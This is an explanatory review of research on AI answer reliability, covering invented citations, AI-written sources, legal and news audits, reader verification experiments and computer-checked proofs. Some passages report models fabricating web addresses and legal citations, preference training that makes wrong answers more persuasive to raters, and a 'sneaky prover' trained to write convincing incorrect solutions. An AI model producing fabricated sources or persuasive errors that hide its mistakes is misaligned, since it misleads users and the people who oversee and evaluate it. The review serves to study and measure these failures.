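Across all ten systems, between 3% and 13% of addresses had probably never existed, and between 5% and 18% did not load. Gemini's deep research reports contained 113 addresses on average, so a typical report had about 15 that were probably invented.

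The reason for a dead link matters to developers because it determines the fix. About two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research led to pages that had once existed, which suggests that it found them through an outdated search index. GPT-4.1 and three other OpenAI models together produced about 110 dead links, none of which had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues think these models may have been writing addresses that did not come from their search results. A fresher index would help with outdated links but not with invented addresses.

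They also report that deep research agents invented 10.7% of the web addresses they gave, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. But they tested only two such agents, and almost three quarters of the agents' addresses came from Gemini. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, which is below the average for ordinary search.

The team calls its estimates lower bounds, which is too confident. The archive does not save every page, so the method counts a real page as invented if it disappeared before anyone archived it. This would inflate the rate, probably most for obscure pages.

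In a second test, three newer models answered 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. About 8% of the 168,021 web addresses the models gave failed to load. Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate was 4.0% in mathematics but 17.4% in healthcare and medicine, where a missing source could do more harm.

Dead links are easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave the same three models a tool that tests whether a link works before the model finishes its answer. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, called the tool but often ignored the result and gave the same dead links again.

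This experiment tested only whether the links worked. A model that replaces a dead link with a live page on roughly the same subject will pass, even if the new page does not support the claim. This leaves the reader worse off in one respect, because a dead link is at least a clear warning.

Tests of whether a source supports a claim can also miss invented links. About 15% of the URLs in DeepTRACE led to a paywall or an unavailable page. DeepTRACE excluded these from any calculation that needed the source's text, so an invented URL did not lower a product's citation accuracy.

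### Citing pages that another AI wrote

A page can exist and support a claim but still be a poor source, and one possible sign of this is that a language model wrote it. In *Synthetic Sources?* (May 2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos looked for pages written by language models among the sources of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They entered 712 questions about politics, health and the environment on each product's website. Most of the questions came from people who had used AI search tools, and the environmental ones came from users of a climate chatbot.

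The products cited 26,266 different sources, and software extracted the text of 19,154. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified 3,056 of these, or about 16%, as AI-generated. The rates by product were 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. These rates are not directly comparable with the 16%. ChatGPT's 7.3%, for example, is a share of all its sources, including those whose text the software could not extract, so the true figure is probably higher.

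The detector errs mainly by missing AI text. In one check, it correctly classified 200 human texts and 200 AI texts. In another, it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. This suggests that 16% is too low for the pages it examined. The share among all cited sources could be higher or lower, because many of the sources the software could not read were PDFs and videos, and official reports are often PDFs.

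A citation is weaker as independent evidence when the cited page is AI-written, though the page may still be correct. Some of the pages that Pangram flagged were on the websites of government bodies and established newspapers, and a researcher may have used a model only to improve the English of a sound paper. Factually, which describes itself as an AI-powered research tool and admits that accuracy is hard, was among the sites with flagged pages that the products cited most often. Suppose a model writes there that the Harrow Bridge opened in 1934, and a chatbot then repeats the year and cites the page. The answer is grounded and the link works, but the reader's only evidence for the year is what the first model generated.

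The flagged pages were spread over 1,754 websites, and two thirds of the sites had only one flagged page. Blocking a few sites would therefore do little. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not test whether the flagged pages contained more errors than the others, and without that comparison we can't judge how much harm the flagged pages do.

### Legal research: correct law, wrong case

Lawyers need the right rule and a case or statute that establishes it, so an audit of legal tools has to grade both. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three products: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. They published their 202 questions and their plan before the tests, so they could not later keep only the questions the tools got wrong. People then read every answer and its citations.

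Their coding scheme has two variables, which they illustrate by asking whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The Supreme Court recognised that right in *Obergefell v. Hodges* in 2015.

| Variable | Code | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | correct | There is such a right. |
| | incorrect | There is no such right. |
| | refusal | The tool declines to answer. |
| Groundedness | grounded | There is such a right, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*. |
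| | misgrounded | There is such a right, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*. |
| | ungrounded | There is such a right, with no case. |

*Miranda* requires American police to inform suspects of their rights and has nothing to do with marriage. The misgrounded answer is correct, so it would get full marks on a test that compared only its conclusion with a reference answer. A lawyer who copied it into a brief would state the law accurately but look incompetent in court.

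Magesh and colleagues then combine the codes into three results. An answer is *accurate* if it is correct and grounded, *hallucinated* if it is incorrect or misgrounded, and *incomplete* if it is a refusal or has no citation for its key points. They treat a missing citation more leniently than a wrong one because only the wrong one makes a false claim about a source.

| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete |
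|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | about 17% | about 18% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | about 33% | about 25% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | about 17% | over 60% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about equally often, but Lexis+ AI gave about three times as many accurate answers. A buyer comparing only hallucination rates would have missed this difference. All three legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without access to documents.

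The companies had promised more than this in their advertising. LexisNexis claimed that its linked legal citations were "100% hallucination-free". Magesh and colleagues point out that this could be true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it cited a real case in which another judge wrote the opinion.

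"Grounded" has a stricter meaning in their study than in most computer science. A source must support the claim and also be valid law for the relevant place and time. In a trial before the main study, Lexis+ AI described the test for abortion laws set by *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* and linked to a later case that discusses it. The later case was real and still valid, but the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. An entailment model that compared the answer with the linked case might well have passed it, because finding the mistake requires knowing or looking up that *Casey* was overruled.

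The team coded groundedness only for correct answers, so the results do not show how many incorrect answers faithfully repeated an outdated or irrelevant source and how many had no basis at all. The coding scheme also counts an answer as correct even if it covers only part of the question, so some "accurate" answers could omit something a client needs.

These rates describe the tools as they were in spring 2024. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon afterward, which the study did not test. Thomson Reuters refused three requests to test Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and allowed it only after the first version of the study had appeared without that product, which then hallucinated more than any other legal tool tested.

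### News: facts, sources, opinion and context

*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025 by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, assessed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries examined the answers in June and July 2025. They gave each answer separate marks for whether its facts were right, whether its sources supported it, whether it distinguished opinion from fact, and whether it provided enough context.

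The audit found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common weakness, with serious problems in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems. Those two shares add up to 51%, so at least 6% of all answers had both. At least 25% had a significant problem but no major accuracy problem.

Reports of the study often left out this distinction. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* gave an error rate of 45% in its headline, more than twice the share of answers with major inaccuracies. The other problems still matter. An answer can give the facts correctly but credit them to a broadcaster that never reported them, or present a politician's opinion as the broadcaster's own finding. Either mistake could damage the broadcaster's reputation, even if the reader got the news they wanted.

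In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center published a test of eight AI search tools in Columbia Journalism Review as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. They gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address of each. An ordinary Google search found every original among its first three results, but the AI tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 requests incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Grok 3 linked to an error page in 154 of its 200 answers, including some that identified the right article. The tools also seldom expressed doubt. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signalled uncertainty only 15 times.

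People rarely paste in a paragraph to find out where it came from, so the error rates on this task are weak evidence of how often the tools got ordinary news questions wrong. But a tool that cannot match a paragraph to its article is unlikely to attribute sources reliably in other tasks.

In 2026 the startup Forum AI tested four chatbots on 3,136 questions about politics, the economy, health and other subjects. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that 90% of answers about the coming US midterm elections had a material flaw, which could be a factual error, a clear partisan lean, or a citation to an outlet controlled by a foreign state. The 90% figure therefore counts a true statement cited to such an outlet the same way as a false voting date. Forum AI calls the answers "expert-judged", but News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports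 that the company used its own AI model to grade them. Anthropic, which makes one of the four chatbots, asked to see the data.

Another test that summer gave a much more favourable impression. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, asked chatbots and search engines about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, although the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The two tests are compatible, since a chatbot can correctly reject a Russian fabrication and still give a one-sided answer about a candidate's tax plan. Their headlines differ so much mainly because the auditors asked different questions and counted different faults.

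### The timing and choice of questions

Most audits use each question only once, so they cannot distinguish a stable error from an occasional one. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to several chatbots every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) marks the answers separately for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and fairness on civic questions. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old figures as current or gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. An answer can become outdated without any change to the chatbot. For example, if a benefit rate changes in April, an answer that was correct in March becomes wrong.

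News can also improve an answer. From February 2026, Full Fact asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about false claims shortly before it published articles on those claims and again afterwards. Its August report lists 39 major errors from the first five months. Three of the models mistook a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window for a real one, and all three corrected themselves once the article was online. Other errors remained, and Grok withdrew a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani but then wrongly denied that he was mayor of New York. The report does not give the number of answers examined, so readers cannot calculate an error rate.

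Google and OpenAI both objected that Full Fact had used the connection for software developers instead of the products that consumers use. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the claims in the company's own tests. The first objection is reasonable, since the website may use another model or search differently. Google's retest is weaker evidence because the company ran it after Full Fact had contacted it, when Gemini could already find the charity's articles. The retest shows what a user would have read in late August, which may differ from what the website said on the day a false picture began to spread. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* gives the same reason for testing false claims in the month they circulate, and adds that a user's subscription, location, language and earlier conversations can also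 change the answer.

The choice of questions affects the rates as much as the timing does. In the study by Magesh and colleagues, more than a third of the legal questions concerned recent changes or differences between courts, and another tenth contained a deliberate mistake. Such questions are good for finding weaknesses, but a lawyer who mostly looks up settled rules would probably see fewer errors. Using real user requests, as DRACO does, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because researchers still decide which requests to keep, and different products' customers may want different things.

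The sources that auditors cannot open may include some of the best. Allaham and Diakopoulos had no text for 27% of the sources they collected. In the larger test by Rao and colleagues, sites blocked the software from opening between 6.6% and 17% of addresses, depending on the model. Most of these addresses belonged to academic publishers such as ScienceDirect. If a medical answer cites two paywalled journal articles and a free health blog, an automated audit may judge its citations by the blog alone.

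## Experiments on whether readers can catch errors: measuring verifiability

An audit may find that every citation in an answer is accurate, but the reader may not have opened any of them, or may not have understood them. To measure verifiability, researchers therefore need to give readers some wrong answers and see whether they catch them.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, split catching an error into three steps. The reader has to suspect that an answer may be wrong, check it against something else, and act on the result. A reader can fail at any step, for example by doubting the year given for the Harrow Bridge but using it anyway, or by looking it up and misreading the source. All 18 studies in their review examined whether people relied on the AI's answer, but only six examined checking and only two examined doubt. Such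 studies can show that people accepted a wrong answer, but often not which step failed.

### How often people open the sources

The best evidence on how often people check sources in everyday use comes from browsing records. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers Google searches made in March 2025 by 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary above the ordinary results, and 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. People clicked on a cited source in 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

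The 1% is approximate. The researchers looked only for clicks on the first three sources. They also repeated the searches in April to find out what the summaries contained, so some people may have seen a different summary or none. On a phone, the sources may also stay hidden until the user taps a button.

People who type a full question see more summaries and may want only a quick answer, which could explain some of the difference in clicks on ordinary results. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tested this on the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, adjusting for the length and wording of each search and for each person's habits. People still clicked on fewer results when a summary was present, although the gap was smaller for longer searches. The data are observational, so they can't show that the summaries caused the difference.

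In a more recent British survey by Ipsos, one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*). Pew's lower figure of 1% is a share of visits rather than people, so both could be right, since someone who opens one link a month might truthfully say they click through. The Ipsos figure is also self-reported, and the survey was part of a study for a publishers' association, whose members lose money when readers don't click.

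People check more when they have a task to complete. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people difficult factual questions and gave them an AI system's replies, half of which included links. People opened at least one link in about 26% of the cases where links were available, but 189 of the 308 never opened any.

Readers are often sensible not to open a source. Someone who wants to know when a shop closes gains little from reading three web pages. But if almost nobody opens a product's citations, even accurate ones directly protect very few of its users from errors.

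### A score for how well justifications expose errors

People may not be able to tell whether an answer is right even after reading everything. Zhu and colleagues developed a score for the error verifiability of a model's *justifications*, the reasoning or explanations it shows with its answers.

The method needs two judgments of each answer, which may come from different raters. In the first, a rater sees only the question and the answer and decides whether the answer is right. In the second, a rater also sees the justification before deciding. The answers fall into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the first judgment was right. Each group has a share of second judgments that were right, and the score is the average of these four shares.

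Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. The table shows invented results for two readers, one who accepts every answer and one who has helpful justifications.

| Answer | First judgment | Number of answers | Second judgment right: accepts everything | Second judgment right: helpful justifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | accepted | 800 | 800 | 780 |
| Right | rejected | 100 | 100 | 70 |
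| Wrong | accepted | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Wrong | rejected | 40 | 0 | 36 |
| Accuracy | | | 90% | 91.6% |
| Score | | | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The first reader is 90% accurate but catches no errors. The shares for the four groups are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the score is 0.5, the same as for tossing a coin. The second reader's shares are 0.975, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9, which give a much higher score even though overall accuracy is barely higher. A reader who ignores the justifications and repeats the first judgment every time also scores 0.5, because the shares are 1 in two groups and 0 in the other two.

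With equal weighting, the 40 answers in the last row count as much as the 800 in the first, so a few unusual cases among the 40 can change the score a lot. The score also counts rejecting a right answer and accepting a wrong one as equally serious, which is not true for every use.

Zhu and colleagues had 19 university students judge answers to competition-level mathematics problems with and without the justification. The students had first passed a test of mathematics and English, and they had up to four minutes for each answer and no scratch paper. They were right 83.6% of the time without the justification and 80.9% with it. Each student made eight judgments of each kind, so the difference is about four judgments out of 152 and could easily be chance. The students could evidently judge most of the answers without the justifications, which did not noticeably improve their accuracy.

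All the other results come from model raters. Three small commercial models, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made both judgments. They agreed moderately with the students, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5. The researchers reached that level by letting the models reason briefly before judging an answer alone, but not before judging an answer with its justification. The comparison with people covered only mathematics. For factual questions, the scores show what leads other language models to accept an answer, and it is unknown whether people would respond the same way.

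### More accurate models and harder errors

More accurate models tended to have lower scores. The table gives results for six of the seven models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. The last two columns show how often raters who had the justification recognised a wrong answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Score | Caught, if first accepted | Caught, if first rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
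| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 0.80 | 60% | 76% |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 88.2% | 0.79 | 51% | 77% |
| Grok 4 | 92.7% | 0.63 | 7% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.57 | 7% | 26% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.2% | 0.64 | 22% | 43% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.8% | 0.65 | 16% | 36% |

The pattern has exceptions. On MATH500, a harder set of problems, Llama 4 Maverick got 90% right and had the highest score of all seven models, 0.83.

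It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the justifications. The test used 200 questions from each set, so the figures for a model that is wrong 2% of the time are based on only a handful of questions. Those are probably the hardest questions, which the raters struggle with too. Some may have faulty reference answers, in which case a rater who accepted the model's answer was right. The results are good evidence that a stronger model's remaining errors are harder to catch, but they don't establish that its explanations are more misleading. To test that, researchers would have to keep the error the same and change only the explanation.

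Zhu and colleagues also followed two model families through their training. One stage was preference optimization, in which a model learns from choices between pairs of answers. Before this stage, raters who saw Tulu's justifications on GSM8K caught 71.7% of the wrong answers that had passed the first judgment. After it, they caught 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made all the model's answers more fluent, which removed clues to its mistakes.

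Tulu's overall score on GSM8K also fell, from 0.854 to 0.823. It rose on the other three sets of questions, and so did the score for the second family, OLMo. Across both families and all four sets, raters caught a smaller share of the wrong answers in 14 of 16 comparisons. In all eight comparisons of right answers that had failed the first judgment, raters accepted more of them. The justifications seem to have become more convincing whether the answer was right or wrong, much as with the approval-trained models that misled raters in earlier experiments. Because the score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, it can rise while errors become harder to catch, so the separate figures for wrong answers are more useful to anyone worried about errors.

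The team then tested whether rewriting a justification, with the answer unchanged, would help:

- **Changes of style.** A model put the justification into numbered steps, made it more formal or shortened it. On GSM8K, all three rewrites lowered the score for all three models tested. Elsewhere the effects were small and mixed.
- **Comparison with other attempts.** A model compared the answer with several alternative answers to the same question and rewrote the justification to point out where they disagreed. This raised every score in mathematics, by 0.02 to 0.08, but it did not reliably help with factual questions.
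- **Outside fact-checking.** A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each claim, and the rewrite added a visible note wherever it found a problem. This raised every score on factual questions, by 0.03 to 0.09.
- **Expressions of doubt.** A model rewrote the justifications of its least confident answers to sound uncertain. The gains were usually below 0.02, and rewriting every justification that way worked about as well.

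The two methods that worked gave the rater new information. The fact-checking result is not very surprising, because a note marking a claim as false supplies much of what the rater has to work out. Fact-checking also requires a better model, which could often have answered the question itself. The failure of the last method is consistent with the earlier finding by Steyvers and colleagues that readers respond sensibly to expressions of doubt. These small models mostly could not distinguish their wrong answers from their right ones, so they expressed doubt about the wrong ones too rarely to help the rater.

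### Full articles, retrieved passages and explanations

A larger experiment compared three ways of helping people check an answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 American adults and told them that an AI system had extracted facts from three popular-science articles about threatened animals. For each article, participants judged five answers, such as the location of the study, the threats to the animal and the main finding. About 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers created the wrong answers by asking a model for plausible but incorrect ones. For example, they gave an article about Scotland the false location "Alberta, Canada".

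Each participant had one of three kinds of help. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer, and the third saw an explanation from a language model that Irons and colleagues had asked to justify the answer.

| | Full article | Retrieved passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
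| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Average time for a right judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows are estimates derived from the first two. Let x be the share of right answers that a group accepted and y the share of wrong answers it accepted. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, then

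acceptance = 0.7x + 0.3y

accuracy = 0.7x + 0.3(1 − y)

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes x and gives

y = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

For the group with explanations, this is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 60%. The results are approximate because 30% was an average across participants.

The three groups were about equally accurate, and the differences in the second row could be due to chance. But the groups made different mistakes. Out of 100 answers, the group with explanations would accept about 18 wrong answers and reject one right answer. The group with passages would accept six wrong answers and reject 11 right ones. Someone compiling a medical database would probably prefer the mistakes of the group with passages, since a right answer that is rejected only has to be looked up again.

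Overall accuracy would be even more misleading if errors were rarer. If only 5% of answers were wrong and each group accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the group with explanations would make about five mistakes per 100 answers, the group with the full article ten, and the group with passages 16. Explanations would seem to help most, even though readers who had them would still accept 60% of the wrong answers. When right and wrong answers are given equal weight, as in the score developed by Zhu and colleagues, the groups with articles and passages both reach about 82% and the group with explanations about 69%.

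The explanations had an unfair advantage in persuading people. Participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. That AI was actually told to argue for the answer, though it sometimes objected to a wrong one anyway. An explanation from a model that had looked for mistakes might have worked better. Still, participants had good reason to trust what they saw, as users of real products often do.

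All three groups were about equally accurate on simple answers, such as a location, but on lists and summaries, people with the full article did better than people with the explanation. A list may need evidence from several parts of an article, which makes it harder to check and more tempting to accept without checking.

The study gives little evidence of how often people would check without being asked. The researchers excluded articles for which a participant had not opened enough of the supporting material, so the results describe people who had at least looked at it. The errors were also invented, and a model's real mistakes may be harder or easier to spot. Professionals with a stake in the data might be more careful. The groups given passages and explanations might have done better with access to the article as well.

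### What an explanation has to do

To explain why some kinds of help work and others don't, Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In their view, showing how the AI reached its answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for that improvement.

Their main example is a maze. An AI system answers that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze, trust the answer or ignore it. If the system draws the path, the person can follow it in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. A path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that no other path exists, though. A small change in the question can also make the same explanation useless. If the maze has three exits and the question is which one is nearest, the person would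 need to see the shortest path to each exit, not just one path.

Fok and Weld compare this with a class of problems in computer science whose solutions can take very long to find but are quick to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points share a colour. Finding such a colouring may require an enormous search, but checking one only requires looking at each connection.

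Many everyday explanations don't let readers check whether an answer is correct. When a system classifies a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it, readers still can't tell whether the classification is right, because the review may end by calling the film terrible. By contrast, if the question is where Einstein was born and the system highlights a sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace as Ulm, readers can confirm the answer from that sentence.

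As evidence, Fok and Weld listed results from earlier studies on 29 tasks and looked for cases where a person and an AI together did better than either alone. This happened in all five tasks with explanations that allowed verification. It happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well with only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. The evidence would be more convincing if people who had not seen the results had decided this.

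Verifiability can make a poor system useful. Suppose a person gets 80% of a set of questions right and an AI gets only 10% right, but the person can always tell when the AI is right. The person accepts those answers and works out the rest alone. If the person is also right on 80% of the questions that the AI gets wrong, the expected accuracy is 10% + 0.8 × 90%, or 82%. The gain is small, and the calculation leaves out the time spent checking, but without verification the person would do best to ignore the AI.

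The experiment by Kim and colleagues also fits this argument, though the effects were modest. Each participant answered eight two-choice questions and saw replies from a fictional system called Theta, which was right half the time. The replies came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The last column of the table averages people's accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
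|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without help, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of people got right in a trial. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, but people still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. Sources also made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong.

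When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but opened none. People chose whether to open a source, so those who did may also have been more careful in other ways. Opening sources roughly doubled the time spent on a question. The links led to real, mostly accurate pages, which makes them better than the links in many products, but most people who opened one still got the wrong answer when Theta was wrong.

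An explanation can also help readers catch a wrong answer by contradicting itself. Asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, Theta wrongly answered yes, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained such contradictions. People agreed with those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by accident on just three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference. If the effect is real, a model that learns to write more consistent explanations could make its mistakes harder to catch without making fewer of them.

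Companies often rely on a general warning that the system can make mistakes. In the studies Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, such warnings had weak and mixed effects. One of these studies found that the standard ChatGPT warning did not change how medical students used its advice on diagnoses. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, probably because people then know which answers to check.

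Readers with access to the underlying data can check an answer against it as well as read an explanation. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 22 people an article based on statistics, the dataset behind it, and tools including an automatic checker, a chatbot, a table and a chart builder. Some people started with the AI's verdict and confirmed it by hand, some checked by hand first and then turned to the AI, and others used both together. They checked the AI's conclusions mainly with charts. The study was small and exploratory, and participants had been told to check facts, but it suggests that some readers will test an AI's verdict when they can do so beside the text.

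### Training models to write checkable answers

Developers can also train a model to write answers that people can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems. They first trained a model only to reach the right final answer. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made more mistakes and took longer than with solutions written before the training.

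The alternative was a game between two models. A small model, the *verifier*, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A much larger model, the *prover*, writes solutions in one of two roles. Its task in the helpful role is to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role to write incorrect solutions that convince it. The researchers then retrain the verifier on a mixture that includes the new solutions and start another round.

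The rewards in the most successful version work as follows. Let s be how much more convincing the verifier finds a solution than the average solution in the same batch. A solution that is no better than average gets −1. Any other solution gets these points:

| Role | Right solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +s | −s |
| Sneaky | −s | +s |

Ordinary training on approval rewards a convincing wrong answer as much as a convincing right one. In a prover-verifier game, the helpful prover loses more points for a wrong answer the more convincing it is. The sneaky prover gives the verifier difficult wrong solutions to learn from.

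Over several rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly, although they took no part in the training. By the end, the solutions were as easy to judge as those from before the training, and many more of them were right. But the model was less accurate than the one trained only for right answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*.

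The method worked when the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. With a ten-thousandth, the method's training became unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to check, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

The game also trains a model to hide errors. In later rounds the sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler and contractors caught fewer of them, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the human test had design flaws. A developer could use the sneaky prover's solutions to train better checkers, but would have to ensure that the model never played that role with users. The method also needs problems with known answers, because the rewards depend on whether a solution is right. It is unclear how to apply it to a legal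 opinion or a research report.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a model could avoid the legibility tax by separating its working from the solution it shows to the reader. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) takes up this idea. One model, the solver, works out the answer in rough notes. Since it doesn't have to write for a reader, its accuracy need not suffer. A second model, the translator, turns the notes into a clear step-by-step solution with the same reasoning and answer. To challenge the verifier, a "sneaky" translator writes solutions that look clear but end in a wrong answer.

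The design depends on the translator preserving the solver's mistakes. If the translator obscures a faulty step in the notes, the reader will find the error harder to catch than in the original.

### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a reader can leave most of the checking to a program. Proofs written in the language Lean are detailed enough for a computer to check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

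At one line per second, a person working eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it. Nobody has to do that to know that the theorem is true. A reader who wants to check the result needs to examine what the proof claims to establish. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, and says that

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, ..., then the real part of s is 1/2.

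The reader has to confirm that the Lean version of this statement means the same thing, that it uses the usual definition of ζ, and that the proof adds no assumptions. If the Lean statement differed from the hypothesis, the checker could accept a correct proof of something else. The reader also has to trust the checker, which is much smaller than the proof and has had many other users.

This is the maze example on a very large scale. The hypothesis had gone unproved since 1859, but checking a Lean proof of it is mechanical. Mechanical checking also removes the weakness in the experiments described above, because the proof checker rejects a faulty step even when a model could make the same argument fluent and persuasive in English.

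A computer check can confirm that a proof is correct, but the reader may still have no idea why the theorem is true. Mathematicians usually want a proof to explain which ideas make it work and whether those ideas apply to other problems. A shorter version of the proof, which appeared on 25 November, has 76,000 lines. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that computer checks confirmed this version too. Reading it at one line per second would take about 21 hours, and understanding it would take far longer.

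Even the certificate is verifiable only to some readers. A mathematician who knows Lean can inspect the statement and run the checker, but most other people have to rely on the mathematicians who did so, much as they rely on experts for other results. The method also works only for claims that can be stated exactly and derived from accepted assumptions. A program could check the arithmetic in a report on the Harrow Bridge, but someone would still have to consult the archive to check the year the bridge opened.

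## Trials and expert ratings: when a correct answer is unfit for its purpose

A reader can confirm that an answer is right and still be unable to use it. For example, a railway historian who needs the exact date of the first train over the Harrow Bridge can't use "1932", even if the year is correct. Researchers study such failures by running trials in which people use answers to make decisions, and by asking experts to grade answers against a particular user's needs.

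### How a true answer can fail

Every answer in this table is true.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| It answers a different question. | A driver asks whether a lorry may cross the Harrow Bridge and learns how long the bridge is. |
| It omits a condition that matters to this person. | A man with a stomach ulcer learns that ibuprofen relieves back pain. |
| It is too vague. | A tenant asks how much notice a landlord must give and learns that it depends on the law. |
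| It is too precise. | A hiker asks whether to take a coat and gets hourly temperatures to two decimal places. |
| The user cannot act on its form. | A parent with a measuring spoon gets a dose in milligrams per kilogram. |
| It misleads by what it implies. | A buyer learns that a used car passed its last inspection, which was nine years ago. |
| It lacks the evidence the use requires. | A lawyer gets the right rule without a case to cite in court. |

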